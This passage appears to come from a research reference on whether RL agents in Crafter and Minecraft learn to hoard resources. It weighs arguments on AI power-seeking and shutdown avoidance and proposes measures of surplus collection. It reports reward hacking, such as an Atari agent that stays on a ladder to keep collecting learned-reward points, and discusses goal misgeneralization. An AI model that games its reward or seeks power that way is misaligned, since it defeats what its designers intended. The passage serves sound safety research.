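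In Crafter, if an agent is rewarded only for drinking and its discount factor is 0.99, spending 50 steps collecting wood first reduces the discounted value of the drink by about 40%.

Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random. He gives each possible world, or way things might turn out, a number for how well it satisfies the agent. He assumes that these numbers are drawn independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one act is gathering supplies and the other is going straight to the goal.

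With more than two options, or several decisions in a row, Gallow does find some biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance, which he measures (for normally distributed desires) by

$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if the agent performs act $A$. An act with one certain result scores 1, and an act with four equally likely results scores 0.5. The average over several worlds rarely comes out very high or very low, so an act with a certain result is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance.

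He also finds a bias in many decisions towards keeping one's current desires, and another towards choices that lead to further choices. Suppose a machine can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and choose a different one tomorrow. If there are ten prizes in all, with values drawn from the same distribution, today's is the best only one time in ten, so the machine waits nine times in ten.

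But having further choices is different from having resources or safety. In another of Gallow's examples, a safe option ends the game, while a player who chooses Russian roulette and survives gets to choose again. An agent with random desires is more likely to choose roulette, because more possible plans begin that way.

Gallow and his opponents differ mainly in what they let an agent care about. Gallow treats drinking after chopping wood and drinking straight away as different worlds, and an agent may prefer either. Gathering therefore rules out some possibilities even when the agent ends up with the same drink. Tarsney's strongest results apply only when one option keeps everything the alternative offers. Crafter's reward is closer to Tarsney's description, since it depends on achievements and health, not on the route taken. But the agent may have learned to pursue something other than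 the reward, and discounting makes a reward worth less after a detour.

Gallow also objects that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is worth having, but so are birthday candles that require no sacrifice. Tarsney replies that his results have practical content because they imply that an agent may give something up, or accept a small risk of a bad outcome, to reach a more powerful position. A commenter on the forum post *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* argues less formally that more resources let agents achieve goals better and with more certainty, so people who see no risk should carry the burden of proof. That argument supports the usefulness of resources, which Gallow mostly grants, but it doesn't address what agents must give up to get them.

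### Tarsney on what power can predict

Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations can always predict an agent's choice without information about its goals. He therefore rejects the idea that one can always predict the choice by asking which option gives the agent more power.

His proof uses a choice between two kinds of control. With ten possible outcomes, it works out as follows:

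- One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely.
- The other option lets the agent raise any single outcome to a probability of 3/12 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each.

Suppose an agent accepts any of nine outcomes but wants to avoid the tenth. Ruling out the tenth guarantees it a good result, while making one of the other outcomes more likely gives it only an 11/12 chance of one. But an agent that wants just one of the ten outcomes has a 1/4 chance of getting it if it makes that outcome more likely, and a 1/9 chance if it rules out one of the others. The two agents would choose different options, so neither option gives more power in a sense that predicts both choices.

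Players of survival games face similar choices. Storing food reduces the risk of starvation, while making a better pickaxe raises the chance of obtaining a particular reward. Whether an agent should stock up on food or look for iron depends on its goal, so a prediction that it will "gather resources" doesn't even specify which ones.

Tarsney thinks this problem is smaller for agents that have a real chance of bringing about almost any outcome, since nearly every goal benefits from that much control. Game agents have far less control than that. For example, a Crafter player with every tool can still starve.

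### Thorstad on stockpiling

Thorstad looks for an argument that would connect what Turner and colleagues proved to their conjecture about accumulating resources, which they expect to come at other agents' expense. An agent that wants to keep its options open need not take as many resources as possible. It can value options without valuing them above everything else, and if it eliminates other agents, it may lose the options that came from dealing with them. Saying that agents seek power doesn't support the conjecture either, because power in the theorem only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that in order to drink green tea or save the whales.

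Thorstad also questions counting states. He replaces the theorem's single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent can move freely and do harmless things, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal, so designers could keep agents from doing harm by telling them about it. But if a sensible agent would ignore the number of states in Dreamland because they are all much alike, then having more states available is no reason to avoid shutdown either.

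The share of Crafter achievements that require wood has the same weakness, since it falls if the swords are left out, even though nothing about wood has changed. The theorem could be defended by counting only states that differ in ways the agent cares about, but predictions would then require information about the agent's goals. The theorem was attractive mainly because it didn't need that information.

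Thorstad's last objection is that reorderings of an agent's rewards matter only if training could easily have produced them. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and no other state above 2. Most reorderings of its values would favour staying on, but the agent will still shut down, because it acts on the values it has. Similarly, Thorstad prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her, and he doubts that a different upbringing could easily have reversed that preference.

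This objection is especially strong for Crafter, where every agent trains on the same list of rewards, so counting all possible rewards is little help in predicting what an agent learns. Krakovna and Kramar's proof partly answers the objection by counting only training-compatible goals, but it assumes that these goals are all equally likely, and Thorstad doubts assumptions of this kind.

Much of his paper concerns a more extreme claim than the one about games, that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. He accepts that a simple agent in a game of keys and chests can come to value keys for themselves. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are also sympathetic to the idea that an AI system might seek power, but not to the point of causing human extinction. They compare such a system to a state that seeks power without obliterating its competitors. All these objections to the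 catastrophic claim could be correct even if an agent had a general habit of collecting a few spare logs.

### What each view predicts

A trained agent may have a general gathering habit, a game-specific gathering routine, or no separate tendency to gather, in which case it gathers when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The third account fits Gallow's and Tarsney's arguments best. The table shows what to expect under each account once training has stopped, assuming that the agent can perceive the change and, in the first row, that someone tells it its goal.

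| What changes | General habit | Gathering routine | Gathering only when it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal no longer needs wood | Stops to collect wood anyway, even for unfamiliar goals | Repeats the collecting sequence from the most similar goal in training | Walks past the trees |
| A table now requires an unfamiliar material | Picks up the new material before learning what it is for | Gathers the old ingredients and gets stuck | Collects the new material once it has learned the recipe |
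| Wood becomes useless | Keeps collecting wood, and picks up unfamiliar useless materials too | Chops familiar trees but ignores unfamiliar materials | Stops collecting wood |
| Death becomes cheap | Keeps the same reserves of food and equipment | Eats and shelters in response to the same cues as before | Carries smaller reserves and takes more risks |

A general habit and a game-specific routine lead to nearly the same behaviour in a familiar world, so an agent that keeps chopping useless trees could have either. Testing the agent with unfamiliar materials distinguishes them better, provided the materials don't look so much like trees or ore that the old routine applies. Another test is to train the agent to ignore useless trees. This should weaken a general habit across all materials, but have little effect on how an agent with only a routine treats other materials.

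Because of the design objection, every row also requires that the agent be able to reach its goal without the gathering in question. If an agent collects the new material because it can't build a table any other way, its gathering is not evidence of a habit.

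## Whether gathering was rewarded directly or learned as a means

A Minecraft agent that carries more wood than any recipe requires may have a general gathering habit, or training may just have rewarded it for every log. A designer can choose among four reward schemes, and how to interpret the extra wood depends on which one was used.

| What earns a reward | What a spare log earns | What a pile of spare logs would suggest |
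|---|---|---|
| The final item only | Nothing | A habit, or an agent that never learned how many logs it needs |
| Each milestone once | Nothing, though the first log earned something | The same, or an agent still repeating the act that earned the first reward |
| Each item up to a cap | A reward until the agent reaches the cap | Little, unless the pile exceeds the cap |
| Every item without limit | A reward every time | Only that the agent learned what its reward favours |

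Crafter follows the second scheme. MineRL's Treechop task follows the fourth, at least up to the 64 logs that end an episode.

### Rewarding only the final item

Rewarding only the diamond would give the clearest test, because every other material would then be purely a means. But an agent that starts from scratch has almost nothing to learn from, since every episode returns zero until it finds a diamond by chance.

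With Minecraft's ordinary controls, such an agent won't even get a log. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, point out that a player who is already facing a tree must attack it for three seconds. The game reads the controls 20 times a second, so one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. If a policy attacks at random on half of all steps, the chance that it attacks on the next 60 is

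$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx 8.7 \times 10^{-19}$$

or less than one in a billion billion. A random player who always had a tree in front of it would need about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ steps on average to get its first log, which is 3.7 billion years of play. Baker and colleagues' reinforcement learning covered about 16.8 billion frames. Over that many steps, the random player would have about one chance in 140 million of getting a log.

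The odds improve quickly once an agent tends to keep attacking. A policy that attacks on 95% of steps completes 60 attacks in a row about 5% of the time, and one that attacks on 99% of steps does so 55% of the time. A training method therefore has to give the agent this tendency or change the controls so that the agent doesn't need it.

Collecting a log is also only the first step toward a diamond. Human players often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. Baker and colleagues tried training an agent from scratch with rewards for every item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, which is far more help than a reward for the diamond alone. The agent still earned almost no reward. It occasionally got sticks by breaking leaves, but it never learned to collect logs reliably.

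*The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) lists three ways around the problem: more efficient exploration, a policy that starts from human play, and extra rewards inferred from human play. The last two make an agent's gathering harder to interpret, because the agent may be copying people or collecting whatever earned it extra rewards.

### Rewarding each milestone once

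The MineRL competitions rewarded each of twelve items once per episode and gave entrants human play to learn from. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and Hofmann, 2019) introduced the diamond task and a dataset of over 60 million recorded observations and actions. No team obtained a diamond that year, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

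*MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the competition's first diamonds came in 2021, when there were two tracks. The research track banned hand-written behaviour, disguised the observations and actions so that entrants couldn't read them, and limited training to eight million steps. The winning entry in that track combined imitation of human players with a hierarchical agent, in which a high-level controller picks among reusable low-level skills. It averaged 77 points, while collecting everything up to the stone pickaxe and the furnace is worth 99, so most of its episodes ended well short of iron tools.

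The other track allowed any method. The winning team, WinOrGoHome, obtained a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes, each lasting up to 15 minutes. Kanervisto and colleagues mention no human demonstrations in the agent's training, but the team supplied a good deal of knowledge by hand. It designed 20 useful actions and blocked some when they made no sense. It also wrote a more elaborate reward to help the agent discover which items depend on which, so the competition's once-only rule describes only how the organisers scored the agent.

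Team X3, the runner-up, wrote a fixed script for every stage except chopping trees, which its agent learned by imitation. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 70% of its runs and found a diamond in 10%. So a fixed script with one learned skill is enough to collect everything a diamond requires, as one would expect from the design objection.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent trained without demonstrations. It learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. The policy and the critic train on sequences of about 15 steps that the world model generates, and the critic estimates the rewards beyond the end of each sequence. The discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 300 steps away keeps about 41% of its value, compared with 5% at the 0.99 that Naderi and colleagues used in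 Crafter.

DreamerV3 earned one point the first time it obtained each of the twelve items, and gained or lost a hundredth of a point with each heart of health. Its controls were easier than a human player's, since it crafted each item with a single action instead of working through menus. The researchers also used a modified block-breaking setting from earlier work, because a policy that chooses actions partly at random has trouble keeping a key pressed.

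After 100 million steps, or about 100 days of play, DreamerV3 had an average return of 9.1. Under the same reward, IMPALA reached 7.1, Rainbow 6.3 and PPO 5.1. Every DreamerV3 agent found at least one diamond during training, and no agent trained with the other three algorithms did. But even at the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4% of its 30-minute episodes.

### Rewarding a set quantity

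VPT, the OpenAI system that Baker and colleagues describe, started from human videos and then practised in the game. Its training had five stages:

1. Contractors played Minecraft while the researchers recorded their screens, keys and mouse movements. The best model used 1,962 hours of this play.
2. A network learned to infer a player's actions from the frames before and after them. It identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy.
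3. The researchers used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy to predict each player's next action. Learning to copy recorded actions in this way is called behavioural cloning.
4. They trained the policy further on videos of players starting out in new worlds.
5. The agent practised in ten-minute episodes by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing too far from the policy it had learned from the videos.

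For the last stage, the researchers worked backwards from the diamond pickaxe, estimated how many of each item a human player would gather, and rewarded the agent for up to that number. The paper's appendix gives these amounts:

| Group | Most of each item that earned a reward | Points for the full amount of any one item |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 8 logs, 16 sticks, 20 planks, 11 cobblestones, and one each of the crafting table, furnace, wooden pickaxe and stone pickaxe | 1 |
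| Coal | 16 torches and 5 pieces of coal | 2 |
| Iron | 3 pieces of ore, 3 ingots and one iron pickaxe | 4 |
| Diamond | No limit on diamonds or diamond pickaxes | 8 for every three diamonds, and 8 for every pickaxe |

The designers split the points evenly over the amount, so each of the eight logs earned an eighth of a point.

The agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal and time limit managed 57%, 15% and 12%. Without the penalty in the last stage, the agent got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, probably because it lost the skills it had learned from videos before it could use them to earn rewards.

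The recipes in the table need only five logs, but the designers rewarded up to eight, because a player might want fuel or have to replace a crafting table. Baker and colleagues report that the agent rarely collected the surplus logs, even though they carried a reward and it had human examples to copy.

The delay may explain why. In Crafter, an agent at a tree needs about one step to collect a spare log, but here it needs 60. With VPT's discount factor of 0.999, a delay of 60 steps reduces the value of all later rewards by about 6%. If the agent expects future rewards worth more than about two points after discounting, moving on is worth more than the eighth of a point for a spare log. This is Gallow's point about what an agent gives up by gathering, and it suggests that the agent took the delay into account. But the paper's description is "rarely" rather than a count, so the result is only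 a hint.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, also specified quantities in the instructions. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of contractor recordings and never played the game during training. It first learned a world model from the recordings, then learned to copy the players, and finally practised by reinforcement learning inside the world model. It trained on 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stick, each with its own reward.

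The researchers tested the agent with a fixed sequence of tasks and a count for each, beginning with ten logs and twenty planks. The planks in the whole sequence add up to 28, which takes seven logs at four planks per log. An agent that followed the instructions exactly would therefore have three logs left over. Those logs come from the researchers' safety margin, so they aren't evidence of hoarding.

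Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in 90% of 1,000 one-hour episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. Before it practised inside the world model, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 17% of episodes and found no diamonds. VPT found diamonds much more often, but the comparison isn't fair because VPT practised in the real game.

The practice also made Dreamer 4 faster, reducing its average time to an iron pickaxe in successful episodes from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. This is some evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning strengthens gathering at the expense of using the materials, since an agent that spent longer gathering should have become slower. However, the instructions moved the agent from one task to the next, so it had little opportunity to stockpile.

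### Rewarding every unit

VPT's reward put no limit on how many diamonds or diamond pickaxes could earn points, because the designers wanted the agent to keep mining and crafting after its first success. A diamond pickaxe takes three diamonds, but an agent that mined ten would have earned 8/3 points for each one, including the seven it didn't need for the recipe.

Limiting how many items are rewarded makes a large difference for common materials. If the designers had given an eighth of a point for every log, an agent that only chopped, with a tree always in reach, could have cut 200 logs in a ten-minute episode and earned 25 points. VPT's best agent earned about that much from the entire route to diamonds.

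Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse this kind of mistake in general. They start with a true reward $r$, which covers only what a person wants for its own sake, and its value function $V_*$, which measures how well placed an agent is to earn that reward. A faulty reward $\hat{r}$ "conflates" the two if, apart from a change of scale and a constant, it is a mixture of them:

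$$c\,\hat{r} + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

Here $c$ is a positive number, $k$ is any constant, and $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. At $\beta = 0$, which the definition excludes, the agent would have the true reward. At $\beta = 1$, its reward consists entirely of how promising each state is.

Their example has three states. An agent starts in a common state, which it leaves with a small probability $\epsilon$ each time it tries. It then reaches an instrumental goal, where the true reward is −1. From there it can stay, or move to the terminal goal, earn a large reward $M$ and return to the common state. The table gives values relative to the common state for $M = 100$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 5% conflation.

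| State | True reward | Value | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The instrumental goal is nearly as valuable as the terminal goal because it is one step away, so even a small share of its value outweighs the penalty for being there. A full circuit takes 102 steps on average, about 100 of which the agent spends trying to leave the common state. Under the true reward, the agent earns 99 points per circuit, or 0.97 per step. Under the faulty reward, it earns about 1.02 per step by completing circuits and 3.9 per step by staying at the instrumental goal. An agent that maximises the faulty reward stays there forever and earns −1 per step under the true reward, which is the worst possible result. With these numbers, conflation of just over 2% would be enough to cause this.

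The paper's main theorem generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation above zero, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, every policy that is optimal for the faulty reward earns −1 per step. Marklund and colleagues prove this only for the three-state example, and they concede that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases. They expect similar trouble when an agent can't often return to high-reward states but can often return to promising states that have low reward themselves.

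Marklund and colleagues take their main example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward function learned from human feedback instead of on the game's score. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. According to Marklund and colleagues, the learned reward function gave points for being close to success, so the agent could collect points indefinitely on the ladder, whereas completing the level would have ended the game.

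They also show how human feedback can produce such a reward. Suppose people compare two possible next steps and choose the one with better prospects, but the training method assumes they chose the one with more immediate reward. With enough comparisons linking all the states, the method learns the value function and treats it as the reward, which is complete conflation.

Crafting games meet the first condition, because diamonds are rare and slow to reach. Whether they meet the second depends on the reward scheme. If every log earned a reward, an agent could stay among the trees collecting points, as the Atari agent did on its ladder. A once-only reward or a cap prevents this, since the points run out, but it doesn't prevent smaller distortions. Baker and colleagues give the example of an agent that has just made a wooden pickaxe. The quickest way to its next reward is to dig straight down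 for cobblestone, but that leaves behind the crafting table it needs to make a stone pickaxe.

Marklund and colleagues discuss what happens when an agent is already rewarded for means as if they were ends. They don't claim that agents come to value means that the reward leaves out.

### Gathering that nobody rewarded or demonstrated

The most useful agents for this question would gather without direct rewards or human examples. VPT meets only the first condition, and only after its video training, when it had learned from tens of thousands of hours of people playing but had not yet received any reward. At that stage it collected flowers and made dyes from them, picked berries and mushrooms, and took rare items from village chests. The simplest explanation is that it copied players who collect flowers, although some of this resembles a general gathering habit because no one had given the agent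 a goal that required dyes. The later stages of VPT and all of Dreamer 4's training combined demonstrations with rewards for materials.

DreamerV3 comes closest to showing that an agent can learn to gather resources as a means. A stone pickaxe takes three cobblestones, a furnace takes eight, and an iron pickaxe takes three iron ingots, each smelted from one piece of ore. The agent therefore needed eleven cobblestones and three pieces of ore, but it earned a reward for only the first of each. Hafner and colleagues note that it had to learn to collect some items several times to reach the next milestone. Because diamonds were so rare, an average return of 9.1 means that in most episodes the agent made at least a stone pickaxe or a furnace, both of which require extra cobblestones. It had no demonstrations, so it must have learned to collect the extra cobblestones without seeing anyone do it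 or being rewarded for them directly.

This shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to gather things as a means, and Crafter agents that collect a second and third log show the same. Neither example shows agents collecting a surplus, because the recipes required all of these items. However, the first cobblestone earned a point, which on Turner's account of reward strengthened the act of mining stone, so some of the later mining could be a carry-over from that reward. The agent could see the largest number of each item it had held during the episode, so it had the information to learn that a second cobblestone earned nothing, but we can't tell from the success rates how much it used that information.

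Hafner's Crafter agents that received an internal bonus for novelty or information also gathered some wood without demonstrations or a reward from the game. A first log changes both the inventory and what the player can do next, so the bonus can explain why they tried chopping, but it doesn't give them a reason to build up a stock.

Testing agents with a material that never earns a reward would better distinguish these explanations. Coal is a candidate in Minecraft because players can burn it to smelt iron, but it isn't one of the twelve rewarded milestones. If an agent trained like DreamerV3 regularly carried more coal than it could burn, neither a direct reward nor imitation could explain the surplus.

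## How to measure collection beyond what a goal requires

A Minecraft agent that carries more coal than it can burn may still have had good reasons to collect it. While mining the coal, it couldn't know how much iron ore it would find later. There is also no penalty for carrying the coal. Crafter has no such penalty either. A move there requires only flat ground, according to Naderi and colleagues, and the reward depends only on achievements and health. In NetHack, however, a heavily loaded character slows down.

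Agents also pick up some items in passing. A Crafter agent that tunnels through a mountain towards a diamond collects stone because the stone is in its way, so a full inventory doesn't show that an agent has a gathering habit. A nearly empty inventory doesn't rule out the habit either, because an agent may mine twenty stones and scatter nineteen of them before the episode ends.

### A definition of surplus

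None of the works cited here measures surplus collection in a crafting game, so the following definition is this reference's own. For one resource, in one episode with a known goal,

$$\text{surplus} = C - U - R$$

- $C$ is the number of units the agent collected, leaving out those it picked up in passing.
- $U$ is the number of units that the cheapest plan for the goal uses. The cheapest plan is the one that earns the most discounted reward, which may not be the one that uses the fewest materials.
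- $R$ is a justified reserve, the extra units that were worth collecting given what the agent could have known at the time.

Suppose a Crafter agent's only goal is a diamond, and it cuts nine logs. The recipes needed to reach that goal take five. If two more logs are a sensible reserve, in case the agent finds iron far from its table and has to build a second table, the surplus is $9 - 5 - 2 = 2$ logs.

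An experimenter can find $C$ by recording every increase in the inventory during the episode, including logs that the agent later used or wasted. Counting stone takes more care because the experimenter has to check whether each block was on the agent's route.

The recipes give a starting point for $U$, but the fastest plan may use more than the minimum. When iron is far from the first table, gathering two extra logs for another table can take less time than walking back. Finding the fastest plan then requires a search over the whole map.

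Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, carried out such a search in a simpler game called Keys and Chests. A mouse in a maze collects keys and uses one to open each chest, earning +1 per chest and nothing for keys. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, there are 720 ways to choose three keys in order, 6 orders for the chests, and 5 ways to interleave them so that the mouse always has a key when it opens a chest. The researchers' program checks all $720 \times 6 \times 5 = 21{,}600$ sequences, adds up the shortest distances between the stops in each, and keeps the sequence with the highest return. Crafter has far more possible sequences, as well as monsters that move, so a search there would probably find a good plan rather than the best one, which would make $U$ an estimate.

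A search also sees the whole map, whereas a Crafter agent sees only part of it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that when an agent can't tell which of several levels it is in, there may be no single policy that does best in all of them. They call the unavoidable shortfall irreducible regret. If an experimenter compared a Crafter agent with the perfect plan and made no allowance for a reserve, the measured surplus would include logs the agent collected only because it couldn't see where the iron was.

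### When a second key is worth a detour

A small example shows how to decide whether an extra unit belongs in the reserve. Suppose each chest is worth 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99. A mouse can take one key, open a chest at step 10, go back for another key and open the second chest at step 30. Or it can spend four steps fetching the second key first and open the chests at steps 14 and 20. The two plans are worth

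$$0.99^{10} + 0.99^{30} \approx 1.644 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99^{14} + 0.99^{20} \approx 1.687$$

The detour is worthwhile even though it delays the first chest. If the second chest always came six steps after the first, the longest worthwhile detour would be six steps.

When only one chest is left, the same detour gains nothing and loses $0.99^{10} - 0.99^{14} \approx 0.036$ points. The key is then surplus, although the mouse has done the same thing.

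If the mouse doesn't know whether there is a second chest, it must weigh a possible gain of 0.043 against a possible loss of 0.036. Fetching the key is worthwhile if the chance of a second chest is above about 46%. In general, a unit belongs in the reserve if its expected benefit, given what the agent could have known, is greater than the loss from collecting it.

How many points an agent loses by a mistake depends heavily on the discount factor. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.999, so the pointless four-step detour loses them only 0.004 points, about a ninth as much. With so small a loss, a few surplus keys could be the result of imprecise learning. Experimenters should therefore report how many points the agent lost by collecting the surplus, as well as the size of the surplus.

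Another way to estimate the reserve is to train a second agent in the test conditions and see how much it collects. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) makes this comparison in Monster Gridworld, where agents collect apples and can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on short episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on episodes of 200 steps. The number of shields the second group collected is an estimate of how many a long episode justifies. This method needs no planner and accounts for the agents' limited view. But if training makes both groups collect too much, the comparison will miss the excess they share.

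### What existing measures count

Abdel Sadek and colleagues come closest to measuring surplus, though not in a crafting game. They report the average number of keys the mouse holds over the episode, in mazes with at most three chests it can reach. Carrying more than three keys suggests that the mouse puts too much weight on collecting them. But a mouse that holds three keys when only one chest is left has two it doesn't need, and a threshold of three doesn't count them as surplus. The average also includes keys that lay on the mouse's route.

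Research on side effects offers another starting point. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns on blue squares or removing red cells. Disturbing green cells doesn't affect its reward, but the benchmark counts it as a side effect.

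Wainwright and Eckersley measure the disturbance by comparing the board at the end of the episode with the board as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. They average each board over 1,000 further steps because both may keep changing. They then calculate the smallest total movement of green cells that would turn one average into the other. A missing or additional cell counts as one unit.

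The right comparison for measuring surplus is an agent that collects what the goal requires, plus a sensible reserve. If an experimenter instead compared a trained agent in Crafter with one that does nothing, five blocks of stone mined for a furnace and a pickaxe would count the same as five mined for no reason.

Wainwright and Eckersley also point out that comparing the board with its starting state attributes to the agent changes that would have happened anyway. They add that comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment can favour inaction even when it is dangerous, as when a driver takes both hands off the wheel. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) describes how hard it is to define a side-effect measure that works across many settings.

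Attainable utility preservation is a training method that deals with what an agent is able to do, so it looks better suited to measuring resources. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, explains that it rewards an agent for its task but penalises it for changing its ability to complete other tasks. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the reward as

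$$r' = r - \lambda \times \frac{|d_1| + |d_2| + \dots + |d_n|}{n}$$

Here $r$ is the reward that an action earns for the task, $r'$ is the reward the agent trains on, and $n$ is the number of other goals. For each of these goals, $d_i$ is the best discounted return the agent could get after taking the action, minus the best it could get after doing nothing for a step. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Because the formula uses absolute values, it penalises gains in ability as well as losses.

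In one SafeLife task, agents trained with this penalty earned 111% of an ordinary PPO agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. In another task, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects. The researchers used just one additional goal, which was generated from random exploration rather than chosen for its relevance.

The penalty doesn't measure surplus, however, because it can penalise collecting a log the agent needs and ignore one it doesn't. Suppose the other goal is to place a Crafter table, which takes two logs and earns 1 point, and the discount factor is 0.99. If an agent with one log is facing a tree, cutting another makes the table worth 0.99, compared with 0.98 if the agent does nothing, so the formula penalises the cut. An agent that already has ten logs can place the table on its next step whether or not it cuts another, so the penalty is zero.

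### Changing the goal and keeping the world

Experimenters can avoid much of this estimation by choosing tests in which the right amount is obvious. For example, they can keep the map unchanged and give the agent a goal that doesn't need the resource. If a Crafter agent only has to drink, $U$ is zero for wood, and the reserve is close to zero when water is in view.

This test requires a goal-conditioned agent, which uses one policy for all goals and is told which one to pursue in each episode. The test doesn't work on an ordinary Crafter agent with a fixed policy. Such an agent observes the game but not the reward, so changing the reward after training doesn't affect its behaviour.

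Because the trees are in the same places for both goals, the number of available logs can't explain a difference in how many the agent cuts. An agent that walks past the trees on its way to water doesn't have a habit of collecting wood whatever its goal. If it cuts as many logs as it would for a table, it is gathering wood even when its goal doesn't require any.

An agent that stops at trees when its goal is to drink may also have failed to understand that goal. An experimenter should check that, apart from these stops, it still heads for water and drinks reliably. An agent that practised drinking as a separate goal has already learned to leave trees alone on that task, so a goal it never trained on is a better test of a general habit.

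### Making the resource useless

The reverse test keeps the goal but removes the need for the resource. An experimenter could start a Crafter agent with every tool it needs, or put more keys than chests in an agent's maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents could still use half the keys in the test, so only keys collected beyond that half can count as surplus.

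If an agent keeps collecting a resource it can see is useless, need doesn't explain its behaviour. The cause could be either a general habit or a routine tied to the familiar object.

The agent must be able to see the change, though. If an experimenter disables the recipe for a table, logs look the same as before. Naderi and colleagues' agent has no memory of earlier steps, so it couldn't learn within the episode from failing to build a table. If it kept cutting logs, that would show only that it couldn't tell the recipe was disabled. Starting the agent with all its tools avoids this problem because the tools appear in the inventory.

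An agent may also respond to the wrong thing on the screen. Langosco and colleagues' game displayed collected keys in a corner, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the displayed keys. A drive to accumulate keys wouldn't explain this well, since the agent already had them.

### Charging for collecting

An agent may collect extra units because there is no penalty for gathering them. An experimenter can subtract some reward for each unit collected and see when the agent stops.

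Subtracting points for excess collection doesn't work as a test of a trained agent, for the same reason that changing the reward doesn't. Subtracting them during training produces a different agent, which has learned to avoid the penalty. Wainwright and Eckersley likewise insist that experimenters use their side-effect measure only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to score well on the measure without learning to avoid side effects in general.

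Distance is a better penalty for collecting extra items, since an agent with a fixed policy can respond to it. Suppose a mouse with one key could open the last chest at step 10, but a second key lies out of its way. The table shows how many points the mouse loses by fetching the second key.

| Length of the detour | Cost at a discount factor of 0.99 | Cost at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 0.036 | 0.004 |
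| 8 steps | 0.070 | 0.008 |
| 20 steps | 0.165 | 0.020 |

An experimenter can find the longest detour the mouse will make for the useless key by moving the key further away. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest modelling a mistaken goal as one that rewards both keys and chests, which would encourage longer detours. At a discount factor of 0.99, a mouse that makes a 20-step detour acts as if the key were worth at least 0.165 points.

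If the mouse stops fetching keys once they are a few steps out of its way, it probably collected them earlier only because doing so took almost no extra effort. Minecraft has a similar obstacle built in, since each log takes 60 attacks to cut, and Baker and colleagues' agent rarely cut the surplus logs. If the mouse continues to make long detours, low effort can't explain its collecting, but it may be bad at judging distances. An experimenter can check this by offering it two useful keys at different distances and seeing whether it takes the nearer one.

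### Editing the inventory and reading the value function

Naderi and colleagues changed parts of a Crafter state, left the rest alone, and recorded how the critic's estimate of future reward changed. An experimenter could use the same method to test whether adding wood raises the estimate. If the estimate rose even when no remaining recipe could use the wood, the critic would have learned to associate reward with wood itself, not just with what the agent can build from it.

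When Naderi and colleagues started with an empty inventory and added wood, a wooden pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe in turn, the critic's value estimate generally fell. They also took two states from each of 10,000 episodes, one a fifth of the way through and one four-fifths, and swapped their inventories. In 89.1% of the episodes, the critic gave both states a lower value with the later inventory.

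Their explanation is that Crafter offers a limited amount of reward, and the critic uses the inventory to work out how much of it the agent has already earned. So if the critic's value estimate falls after someone adds a log, the critic may just be treating the log as evidence that the agent has already earned the rewards for wood, and the drop doesn't mean it has learned that logs are useless.

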